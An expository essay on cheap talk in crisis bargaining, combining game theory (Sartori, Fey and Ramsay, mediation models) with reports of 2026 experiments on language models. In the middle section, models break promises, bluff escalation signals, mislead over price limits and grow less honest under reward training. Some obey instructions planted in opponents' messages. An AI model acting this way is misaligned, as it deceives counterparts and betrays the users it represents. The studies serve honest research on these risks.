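In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), Sartori treats diplomacy as cheap talk in an endless series of disputes. A state that others have caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. A state can therefore have reason to be honest now so that others believe it later.

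This works best for statements about resolve. If B threatens to fight over an island and then gives it up when A refuses to back down, everyone can see that B was bluffing. A false win probability is harder to catch. If weak B claims a 70 percent chance of winning and A believes it, A makes the generous offer and they do not fight. Nobody finds out how a war would have gone, so B's reputation is unharmed.

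A can test B's claim of strength by making the low offer anyway, since only weak B would accept it. But if A tests only one claim in five, weak B will stay honest only if it loses more than 1.6 in later disputes when caught, which is over one and a half times the value of the whole prize. Testing also hurts A, because it leads to war whenever B really is strong. If every weak B were honest, A would have no reason to test any claim, and weak B could then bluff safely.

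Even a war provides little evidence about whether an earlier forecast was right, because a side with a 70 percent chance of winning loses three times in ten. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning any war between them, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. If B loses one war, the probability that B is weak rises only to 70 percent. To become 95 percent sure, A would have to see B lose four more wars than it wins. That would take ten wars on average, even if B really were weak and its strength never changed.

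Repeated dealings can also encourage honesty without anyone detecting a lie. In an example by Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a seller whose goods cost it nothing deals with the same buyer indefinitely. Each good is equally likely to be worth $4 or $9 to the buyer, and without talk the seller would always charge $9. Instead, the buyer states its value at the start of every four sales, and the seller charges that price once and the other price for the next three sales. A buyer who falsely says $4 saves $5 on the first sale but then faces a price of $9 for the next three. An honest buyer pays $9 first and then gains about $6.10 on average from the three sales at $4, if each sale counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Both parties do better than they would without talk.

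Rivals could in principle ration claims of strength in this way. A side that won concessions by claiming to be strong would have to make them in later disputes. But the buyer's value changes at random from one sale to the next, while a state that is strong this year will usually be strong next year, so it would not accept weak terms in three disputes out of four. A war could also end the arrangement.

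### How to read a rival's number

Suppose B reports an 83 percent chance of winning. A needs to consider which types of B would have reported the same figure. In a single dispute over one prize, with no audience or future dealings to restrain B, every type would. A should then ignore the report and rely on its earlier estimate and any other evidence it has.

Subtracting a fixed margin works only if the sender does not adjust to the correction. Some senders don't adjust. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models in a game like Crawford and Sobel's typically announced the truth plus their bias. But a rival government can raise its figures in response, as the general would.

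If the sender's interests are close to the receiver's, the receiver should treat the number as a category. Whether the general with a bias of 0.1 reports 83 percent or 74 percent, the government can conclude only that the chance is above 30 percent, and its best estimate is 65 percent. The government has to know roughly how large the bias is, because if it read an enemy's reports this way, it would estimate 65 percent whether the enemy was strong or weak.

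Some people may tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should. In the two-type example, however, A makes the generous offer only if it is at least 80 percent sure that B is strong. Even if every strong rival claimed to be strong, the claim could change A's offer only if at least three quarters of weak rivals admitted they were weak.

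## How language models use words when interests conflict

Language models, like people, might lie less than game theory implies. Developers train them partly by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be honest, so a model might admit weakness where a government would bluff. In 2026, researchers tested models in simulated wars, games of promises and price negotiations, and compared what the models wrote with what they had seen or later did.

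### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model first wrote a private forecast of its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 to measure the gaps between them, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

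Payne counted a signal as matched if the action fell within 50 points of it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action stopped short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Rivals rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rivals rated its signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
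| Average error of its private forecasts | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| How far rivals' actions exceeded its forecasts, on average | −6 points | +43 points | −55 points |

How often Claude did what it had signaled varied with the stakes. For moves below 200 points, which include diplomacy, conventional war and the first nuclear warnings, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, they matched only 27 percent of the time, and Claude went further than it had signaled in 70 percent of moves. Above 500 points, it went further in 60 percent. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

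The scoring explains part of the pattern. Payne's scale places the conventional options close together and the nuclear ones far apart. A model that signaled border probes (50 points) and then struck deep inside enemy territory (90) would count as matching its signal. One that signaled a single tactical nuclear strike (450) and then took the next option up, an attack on a base in the enemy's homeland (575), would not. Sorting moves by severity also contributes to the pattern, because a very severe action can easily exceed its signal but can hardly fall short of it.

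False signals also had limited benefit because the two sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A signal could build or damage a reputation, but it could not mislead a rival about the move it described. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, which a random accident built into the simulation escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack that turn because earlier false signals had misled it, and it cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said.

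Rivals made little adjustment for how reliable a model's signals had been. They rated Claude's signals highly credible about as often as GPT-5.2's, although Claude's actions went beyond its signals almost twice as often. Each model could see its rival's signals and actions from the previous five turns, but Payne found that opponents failed to adapt to Claude's pattern. GPT-5.2 made 241 explicit conditional threats and Claude made 34. Rivals backed down on the next turn after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's, even though GPT-5.2 followed through less reliably. It is hard to tell whether either model's threats had any effect without knowing how often rivals would have backed down anyway.

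Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but this conclusion rests on a single game. Two copies of Claude, which found each other credible, reached the nuclear options on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with equally high credibility played all 40 turns and never went beyond a nuclear warning. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear options on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. The three games also used different scenarios. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a reputation for restraint can invite attack. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably announced restraint and practised it, and it lost all four against other models. When a deadline made defeat final, it escalated far more and won six of eight.

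Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence, and newer models have superseded all three. The tournament also used only one simulation and one pair of fictional states. Each side's briefing included an estimate of the other's forces, so there was little hidden strength to misrepresent. Most importantly, the signals concerned intended actions. A model can make such a signal true by acting on it, which it cannot do with a false win probability, however hard it tries. The models' forecasts predicted the rival's next move, and no model showed its forecasts to the other side.

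### Promises between model agents

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simpler war game to test whether communication prevents attacks. In each period, two models each chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a model were attacking a passive rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being the only one attacked. Both models knew these rankings, and neither had any hidden strength. Without messages, 65 percent of 80 games ended in war. When the models could post non-binding public messages, 42.5 percent did.

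The prospect of being able to talk seems to have made the models less likely to attack in the first period. The messages themselves cannot have prevented attacks in that period, because the models chose an action and wrote a message at the same time and could read each other's messages only in the next period. Nearly every war started in the first period, both with and without messages. The average number of peaceful periods before a war was 0.02 without messages and 0.03 with them, or about one late war in each set of 80 games.

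*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) had four small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one condition, the models exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. They were told that messages were not binding and that they should read their partner's statements cautiously. In most settings, the average rate of cooperation changed more smoothly from round to round when the models exchanged messages.

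*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), the larger follow-up, covered four games and 19,200 pairs of players. Players switched between their two actions from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Much of this drop reflects the unusual behavior of two models, Qwen and Granite, which changed their action in more than nine rounds out of ten without messages. Their switching rates fell by 83 and 73 percentage points, while those of the other two models fell by only 14.5 and 8.3.

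The only private information in these games was each player's next move, and a player could gain by lying about it. In the follow-up's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who promised to cooperate and then defected against a cooperating partner earned 5 points instead of 3. But both studies were designed to measure stability, so they provide little evidence about how often the models kept their promises. The messages evidently influenced the players, since they raised the rate of mutual cooperation in the follow-up by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. This does not contradict the theory of cheap talk, because repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile and the players did not know when the game would end.

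Other experiments did count broken promises, and the rates range from almost none to most. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), models with a neutral persona broke 1.1 percent of their promises to cooperate, while models with a deceptive persona broke 84 percent. The deceptive models promised cooperation in most rounds whether they then defected or cooperated, so their messages were almost useless for predicting their next action. Those messages carried 0.02 bits of information about it, compared with 0.49 bits for the neutral models' messages. A message that perfectly predicted an evenly balanced choice between two actions would carry one bit.

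*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports much more promise-breaking, even though the models were given no deceptive persona. Nine models played games in groups of three to five, and on average they broke 56.6 percent of their publicly announced commitments. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2 percent. GPT-5 broke 63.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 56.6 percent. But the prompt told each model what it had announced, how many others had announced the same thing, and that it must maximize its outcome. A model may be more willing to break a promise the experimenter assigned to it than one it wrote itself. The games also differed, so the gap between 1.1 and 56.6 percent has no single explanation. It does show that one can infer little about a model's conduct in one setting from its record in another.

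### Reporting a private number

Promises concern what a player will do next, whereas the sender in the honesty benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues has private information about a fact, which is closer to an exchanged forecast. Each of eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver who wanted to estimate it correctly. As in Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender's payoff was highest if the receiver's estimate exceeded the true number by a fixed amount, called the bias. The prompt also told the sender the bias and the payoff rule. The researchers collected 39,569 messages.

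Every model reported the exact number when it had no bias. When the bias was positive, models typically added it to the number, and at a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports fell within 0.002 of the sum. Such reports are false, but a receiver who knows how much to subtract can recover the number almost exactly. The next table shows how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

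| Bias | Most that theory allows in equilibrium | What the models revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The senders gained nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned from a model's other messages how its reports related to the truth and removed the constant offset. If the receiver had accepted every number as accurate, adding the bias would have produced exactly the estimate the sender wanted. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model on the receiving end would discount another model's report, which matters a good deal for exchanged forecasts.

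Being so transparent did not leave the senders worse off. When the bias was 0.12, their typical loss, measured as the squared gap between the estimate they wanted and the one they got, was about 0.016. In the most informative equilibrium it would be about 0.050, because vague messages lead to some estimates that are too high and others that are too low. A strategic sender would still have raised its figures to offset the receiver's correction, but the models did not.

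The four newer models, which reason at length before answering, could evidently work out the vaguer, more strategic message, but did so only with a hint. Telling a model to maximize its own payoff, instead of telling it that honesty mattered, made almost no difference. When the prompt mentioned how many categories the theory predicts, the newer models named a correct category in 20 to 99 percent of messages, while the older models almost never did.

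The conflicts of interest in this benchmark were also mild. The largest bias, 0.12, is less than half the level at which informative talk becomes impossible, and a dispute over a fixed prize is a much sharper conflict.

### Bargaining with a secret limit

Buyers and sellers have conflicting interests when they negotiate a price. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and each gains if the other misjudges that limit. These limits correspond to the least each side in a dispute would accept rather than fight.

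In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some games, each side knew the other's price limit. In others, one or both sides knew only a range for the other's limit, so a side whose exact limit was hidden could in principle get a better price by lying about it. Another model then graded the honesty of the side with private information from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true claims, and 2 withholding information without lying. It graded the credulity of the uninformed side on a similar scale.

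When only one side lacked information, the informed side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. Informed agents thus tended to mislead rather than lie outright, though some did lie. In one game, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed that its lowest price was about $1 higher than it was. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, slightly more trusting than neutral. When each side had information the other lacked, credulity mostly fell a little below neutral. The scores depend on the grader, since a second model gave more scores of 0 for honesty, although it ranked the experiments almost identically.

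The uninformed side usually got the better deal, despite being misled. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, a buyer who did not know the seller's limit got about 70 percent of the available gain, and the seller, who knew both limits, got 29 percent. Uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of games, and informed agents conceded too much in reply. The advantage came mostly from the offers, not the messages. Without messages, in games between copies of GPT-5.2, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed. In bargaining theory, the informed side should do well, but these models mostly failed when they tried to exploit their private information.

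The models reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of games, but their instructions made it clear that some price would suit both sides. Bargaining can fail when that is less obvious. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller in the condition that gave them the least information. They did not trade because the seller turned down a final price of 26, which would have left the seller better off by 3.6 and the buyer by 0.6.

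Some models have the opposite weakness and give their position away. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models with publicly available weights as negotiators for a user in matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Depending on the model, they revealed the user's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. The scripted opponent then offered exactly that limit and refused to move. A simple rule-based negotiator that otherwise captured 70 percent of the best available gain got none of it after a single sentence revealing the limit. The models also obeyed instructions planted in the opponent's messages in 5 to 57 percent of the cases that contained them. The published figures do not include false claims made to the opponent, so they measure indiscretion rather than honesty. A rival might learn something true from an indiscreet model, but the model's owner would have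 good reason to fix or replace it.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have had models exchange win probabilities while bargaining over a dispute. The two-type example from the earlier sections could serve as the design for one. The experimenter would randomly make B weak, with a 30 percent chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 percent chance, and tell only B which it was. B would first report its win probability privately, so the experimenter could check that it understood its position, and then send A a forecast. A would estimate B's chance of winning before and after reading the forecast, then offer B a share. If B refused, a random draw with the true odds would decide the fight.

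The basic measure of honesty would be how often a weak B admits to being weak. The average gap between B's private and public figures would not be enough, because a strong B that truthfully reports 70 percent may still convey nothing if weak Bs report the same. To judge whether A discounts B's claims properly, the experimenter would compare how much A revises its estimate with the revision that B's actual reporting habits justify. If 40 percent of weak Bs admit weakness and all other Bs claim a 70 percent chance, a claim of 70 percent should raise A's estimate of B's chances from 50 to 55 percent. A would be too trusting if it moved to 70 percent and too suspicious if it stayed at 50.

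The experiment would also have to record offers and fights, and compare them with those in games without messages. In the case above, A would still make the low offer after a claim of strength, because the probability that B is strong would be only 62.5 percent, and the generous offer requires 80 percent. Weak Bs could therefore often be honest without changing the number of wars. It would take many games to tell whether enough weak Bs are honest to change A's offers, since a hundred games with a weak B would give the honest share only to within about nine percentage points.

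Two variations would make the results easier to interpret. In one, A and B would share a goal, so any false forecasts must come from poor arithmetic or confusion. In the other, a strong B would gain by looking weak, which would test whether models also understate their strength. The private forecast also needs care, because a model may distort that figure if it treats it as visible to its rival.

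### Whether honesty would survive training to win

In the evidence so far, language models often reveal more than theory predicts, but they don't seem more honest. The clearest case is the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, where the messages were both false and highly informative. According to the same paper, people also often reveal more than the equilibrium predicts in laboratory versions of the game. In the price negotiations, where the conflict was sharper, every model tested tended to mislead. Nobody has measured how much a listener could have learned from those messages, so it is unclear whether models are more informative than theory predicts in the kind of dispute that matters most here.

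Whatever honesty models show may not last once developers train them to win. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and the reward was the model's share of the gain from each trade. Nothing in the reward encouraged deception, and the method penalized the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Honesty still fell, by 0.35 points on the four-point scale for a model trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 for one trained as a seller. Prices moved in the trained side's favour by 35 to 47 percent of the available gain. Under one of the two training methods, the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading. Honesty also fell with goods in much higher price ranges than those used in training.

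Training helped buyers almost entirely through their messages. In one test without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from about 22 percent of the available gain to 1 percent. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers. When a single model learned by playing both roles against itself, its sellers became less honest and the two sides closed fewer deals, which reduced their combined gain by up to 14 percent of what was available.

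This evidence comes from one small model, trained without written reasoning in negotiations that never recurred, so its lies had no later consequences. Training over long series of negotiations in which partners remember broken promises might preserve more honesty, especially about intentions, which are easier to check than win probabilities. Larger models may also stay more honest under the same pressure, though the newer models in the honesty benchmark could follow strategic reasoning when something prompted them to.

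An owner may not need to retrain its model to make it less honest. In the promise experiment, changing the persona raised the rate of broken promises from about 1 percent to 84 percent. A government that receives a forecast from its rival's model cannot see the model's instructions or training, so a good honesty score for the public version would be weak evidence that the forecast is true.

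## What no negotiating procedure can guarantee

Rivals that cannot trust each other's reports might try changing how they negotiate, for example by exchanging more offers, submitting sealed forecasts simultaneously, or letting an arbitrator propose the terms. Most models of crisis bargaining cover only one set of rules, and small changes to those rules can overturn a model's conclusions. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), therefore asked what any negotiating procedure could achieve. Their main condition was that agreements must be voluntary, so either side can reject a proposed settlement and fight, given what it has learned from the negotiations.

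Whether a negotiating procedure can guarantee peace depends on what the two sides do not know about each other. In the 1930s, British officials had a fairly good picture of German armaments but were uncertain about Hitler's resolve, or how far he would go to get what he wanted. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they were uncertain about its strength, in particular how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. If the two sides are uncertain only about each other's resolve, some procedure can always keep the peace, but if they are uncertain about strength and the expected losses from war are small enough, none can guarantee it.

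### Reducing every procedure to honest reports

Because nobody could examine every possible procedure one by one, economists use the *revelation principle*, which Fey and Ramsay take from the game theorist Roger Myerson. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, one can imagine a clerk who privately asks each side for its type and then makes the moves that a side of that type would have made. If a weak side could gain by telling the clerk that it was strong, it could also have gained in the original negotiations by behaving as a strong side does, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Each side therefore does best to tell the clerk the truth, and the outcome is the same as in the original negotiations.

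A procedure is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by reporting itself as another type. An incentive-compatible procedure with honest reports can achieve whatever any other procedure achieves in equilibrium. So if no incentive-compatible procedure guarantees peace, no procedure does.

Rivals may still lie in real negotiations. The clerk gets honest answers only because the outcomes already allow for the temptation to lie. In the two-type example from the earlier sections, A offers 0.3, which weak B accepts and strong B refuses. The equivalent clerk would give B 0.3 if it reported weakness and start a war if it reported strength. Weak B would answer honestly because claiming strength would lead to a war, which it likes less than 0.3, and strong B would do so because it prefers a war to 0.3.

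### When only resolve is private

Suppose both sides know that A would win a war with probability p, but each side alone knows its own costs of fighting. An arbitrator can then prevent every war by proposing that A take the share p and B the rest. Fighting would give each side the same share on average, minus its costs, so both accept. The arbitrator does not need to ask the sides about their costs and would have to ignore the answers.

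Fey and Ramsay proved that, if each side's costs could be as low as zero, every procedure that always keeps the peace must have the same average result. If one type of A could expect a better settlement than another, every type would claim to be that type, since a false claim would never lead to war. All types of A must therefore expect the same share. An A that could fight at no cost would refuse anything below p, and a B that could do the same would refuse anything below 1 − p. These minimum shares add up to the whole prize, so neither side can expect more.

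A resolved government can thus do better than an unresolved one only if the procedure sometimes leads to war. Fey and Ramsay also showed that under any procedure, a side with higher costs of fighting faces no greater risk of war than a side with lower costs, and does no better on average.

Even when a peaceful procedure exists, one side may prefer not to adopt it. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) gives an example in which war costs A 0.1, while B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose A would win 40 percent of the time and can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A does best by demanding 0.9 of the prize. B gives in if its cost is 0.5 and fights if its cost is 0.1, so A gets either 0.9 or a war worth 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The arbitrator would give A only 0.4, so A would rather keep the right to make the demand, even though it brings a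 50 percent chance of war.

### When strength is private

Suppose that both sides know the costs of war but each has private information about its own strength. The stronger a side is, the better its chance of winning, whatever its rival's strength. Fey and Ramsay prove by contradiction that no procedure always keeps the peace in this case.

A side's actual strength affects what it gets only if there is a war, so under a procedure that never leads to war, the settlement depends only on what the sides report. If one report brought a side a better settlement on average, every type of that side would make it. An incentive-compatible procedure of this kind must therefore give every type of A the same expected share, and likewise for B.

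The strongest type of A must also accept the settlement, and it will do so only if its share is at least its average chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. A proposed settlement might reveal something about B and so change A's estimate of its chance of winning. But averaged over all the settlements that the strongest A might see, its revised estimates equal its original one, so its average share still cannot be lower than that minimum. The same reasoning applies to the strongest type of B.

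The two shares add up to 1. Let P be the chance of winning that the strongest type of A gives itself, before it learns anything about B, and let R be the corresponding figure for the strongest type of B. Peace is then guaranteed only if

P − cA + R − cB ≤ 1, or in other words cA + cB ≥ P + R − 1.

When the total costs of war are below P + R − 1, the strongest types together demand more than the whole prize, and no procedure can always prevent war. This applies the bargaining condition from the start of the report to the most confident type of each side. The condition has to hold for those types even when both actual rivals are weak, because neither side can prove that it is not the strongest.

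For a numerical example, let the type of each side be a number between 0 (weakest) and 1 (strongest), with every value equally likely. If A's type is t1 and B's is t2, A wins with probability

p = 1/2 + (t1 − t2)/2.

The strongest A always beats the weakest B and has even odds against the strongest. War costs each side 0.1.

| A's type | Average chance of winning | Least it would accept |
|---|---|---|
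| 0 (weakest) | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 (strongest) | 75% | 0.65 |

The figures for B are the same. The strongest type of each side demands 0.65, so together they demand 1.3. The threshold is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, well above the combined costs of 0.2. Two weak rivals would accept an even split, but the strongest types would go to war if a procedure offered everyone that split. If it instead offered more to sides that said they were strong, weak sides would say so too.

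At or above the threshold, a fixed division that ignores all reports is enough to keep the peace. In this example, if war cost each side 0.25, even the strongest types would accept half. The threshold can never exceed 1, because neither side's chance of winning can exceed 1. So some procedure can always keep the peace when the combined costs of war exceed the value of the prize, as they might for two nuclear powers disputing a small island. Fey and Ramsay think real wars rarely cost that much relative to the stakes.

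### Paying for peace

A third party can make up the difference by adding a *subsidy* to the prize whenever the two sides settle, so that the strongest types on both sides can get what they demand. The subsidy has to be at least the threshold minus the combined costs of war, which in this example is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With a subsidy of 0.3, each side receives 0.65 whatever its strength.

The third party would pay a subsidy of 0.3 to prevent a war that would cost the two sides only 0.2 between them, and it would have to pay even when both were weak and would have settled anyway. The less the war would cost, the larger the subsidy, so the third party would need its own reasons for wanting peace, such as trade or the fear that the war would spread. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a dominant world power might have such reasons, but they also point out that when war costs little, the subsidy can come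 close to the value of the whole prize.

### How much depends on the rules

No change of rules can guarantee peace below the threshold, but the rules still matter at or above it. The two-type example lies exactly on the threshold, since only one division is acceptable to both A and strong B: 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. An arbitrator who proposed that division would always keep the peace, whereas A, when making the offer itself, prefers to risk war with the low offer. If war were any less destructive, even the arbitrator could not guarantee peace.

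Fey and Ramsay find a similar gap in a model by the political scientist William Reed, in which only B knows the odds and A makes a single offer. Suppose that A's chance of winning could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, with every value equally likely. Some procedure can keep the peace once the total costs of war reach 0.2, but those costs must reach 0.4 before A chooses to offer enough for every type of B to accept. At costs between those figures, changing the procedure could eliminate the risk of war without revealing anything about B's strength.

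An exchange of forecasts is also a negotiating procedure, so the same limits apply to it. If it always led to a settlement, a side that reported a 75 percent chance of winning could expect no larger share than if it had reported 25 percent. Reports might still change the terms in particular cases, as long as sides of every strength got the same share on average. Fey and Ramsay proved that, in equilibrium, strong sides do better than weak ones only where there is some risk of war. Governments that want their forecasts to influence the terms therefore have to accept some chance that the talks will fail, unless they can check each other's reports.

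### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the probability of war is above zero, but that probability could be very small. It also gives little information about which rivals will fight, except that if one type of a side faces no risk of war, neither does any weaker type of that side.

The proof assumes that any type can make any claim. If a weak side could not produce the evidence that a strong side can, the strong could receive better terms without tempting the weak to imitate them. The proof also assumes that the two sides' types are independent, so A cannot infer anything about B's strength from its own. If both had bought weapons from the same supplier, and A's tests showed that they worked well, A would expect B to be well armed too. Strong and weak types of A would then have different beliefs about what B was likely to report, so they could disagree about which report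 would bring the better settlement. A procedure might use that disagreement to separate them, and the first step of the proof would no longer hold.

Fey and Ramsay treat private costs and private strength separately and leave the case where both are private for later research. In practice, a government rarely knows its rival's costs or its strength. The peaceful procedure for private costs also requires both sides to agree on the odds of winning, which they don't when their forecasts conflict.

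### A mediator who keeps secrets

By one count, mediators were involved in 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 percent of those from 1990 on. The theorem still applies to a mediator who has no money, army or private intelligence, since mediation is itself a negotiating procedure. But *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how such a mediator can sometimes make war less likely than direct talks would, by controlling what each side learns.

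In their model, each side is either strong or weak. Suppose the two types are equally likely, a strong side beats a weak one three times in four, and equal sides have even odds. The prize is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong side then expects 0.65 from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one, or 0.525 on average. Two strong sides would together need 1.05 to settle, which is more than the prize is worth, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

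One can use their formulas to calculate the best plan for a mediator who hears each side's report in confidence, and compare it with the best honest equilibrium of direct talks. In those talks, each side announces its type to the other at a conference, and a public lottery can decide whether the conference breaks down.

| What the sides report | Direct talks | Confidential mediator |
|---|---|---|
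| Both weak | even split | even split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.65 to the strong side | 0.65 to the strong side 7 times in 9, otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | war 6 times in 7, otherwise an even split | war 2 times in 3, otherwise an even split |
| Overall chance of war | 21% | 17% |

Honest reports are possible in both cases because claiming strength can lead to war, which a weak side fears if its rival is strong. If the two sides learned nothing about each other, no fixed proposal could avoid war more than half the time.

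The mediator does better than direct talks by sometimes proposing an even split when only one side is strong. A weak side then loses less by admitting its weakness, so the mediator can deter lying with less war. A strong side that knew its rival was weak would refuse the even split, because fighting would be worth 0.65. But the mediator also proposes an even split to some pairs of strong rivals, so a strong side that receives the proposal knows only that its rival has a 40 percent chance of being weak. Fighting is then worth 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average, the same as the proposed split, so the strong side has no reason to refuse.

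Hörner and colleagues found that an arbitrator who could enforce the terms would prevent no more wars than this mediator. A mediator does not always have an advantage over direct talks, however. With the same payoffs, the advantage disappears if fewer than three sevenths of rivals are strong. If more than 60 percent are strong, everyone accepts an even split and no mediator is needed.

The plan also requires the mediator to let some avoidable wars happen. When both sides claim to be strong, each would accept an even split, since it gives them 0.5 instead of 0.4 from war, but the mediator must walk away from two thirds of such cases. If the mediator always offered the split, weak sides would expect about 0.56 from claiming to be strong and only 0.44 from telling the truth. Before Hörner and colleagues published their model, Kydd (2003) had argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that models of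 this kind treat the mediator as an automaton, and that a real mediator who wants peace cannot credibly promise to abandon talks that could still succeed. Hörner and colleagues reply that mediators and disputants often recognize the value of being able to quit, but they accept that without this commitment a mediator may do no better than direct talks.

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), pairs of people had to divide a resource, each knowing only their own strength. Some pairs sent messages to each other, while others reported to a computer that could be relied on to follow the optimal plan, which participants knew in advance. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to their opponent, but the pairs who used the computer did not reach peaceful agreements more often.

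One reason is that the plan works only if everybody is honest. In the example above, a strong side that receives an even split is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even one weak side in a hundred claims to be strong, the chance that the rival is weak rises slightly above 40 percent and fighting becomes the better choice. The gain from fighting is tiny, but if strong sides refused every even split to get it, about 36 percent of disputes would end in war, far more than under direct talks. Casella and colleagues found that participants rejected proposals less often than this logic implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation. The participants' other deviations from the best strategy also reduced each player's payoff only slightly but caused a good deal of conflict.

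### Why secrecy does not help with resolve

If the private information concerns resolve, a mediator who relies on what the two sides say cannot improve on direct talks. Fey and Ramsay proved this in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* for mediators with any preferences and any pattern of public and private messages. In their example, A wants to know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.5. If the mediator will pass B's answer on to A, B says 0.1 whether or not it is true. If the mediator will keep the answer secret, B has no reason to lie, but A learns nothing.

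A mediator can help by keeping B's strength secret, because A's prospects in a war depend on it. Leaving A unsure whether B is weak changes what A expects from fighting and can get it to accept less. A's prospects do not depend on how much B would suffer, so hiding B's resolve does not make A more willing to settle. Private information about strength thus makes peace harder to guarantee, but it also lets a mediator achieve more by keeping secrets.

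Fey and Ramsay also re-examined data on 688 disputes between states, in which an earlier researcher had found that mediation promoted peaceful settlements. When they separated mediators by role, those who only helped the sides communicate, and did nothing more, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This fits their theorem, but another possible explanation is that these mediators took on harder disputes.

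### A mediator with its own forecast

A mediator who knows something that the two sides do not can offer more. During a 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games with both governments. According to an account that Fey and Ramsay cite, he told them that neither would benefit from a war. This was in effect a conflict forecast from outside the dispute.

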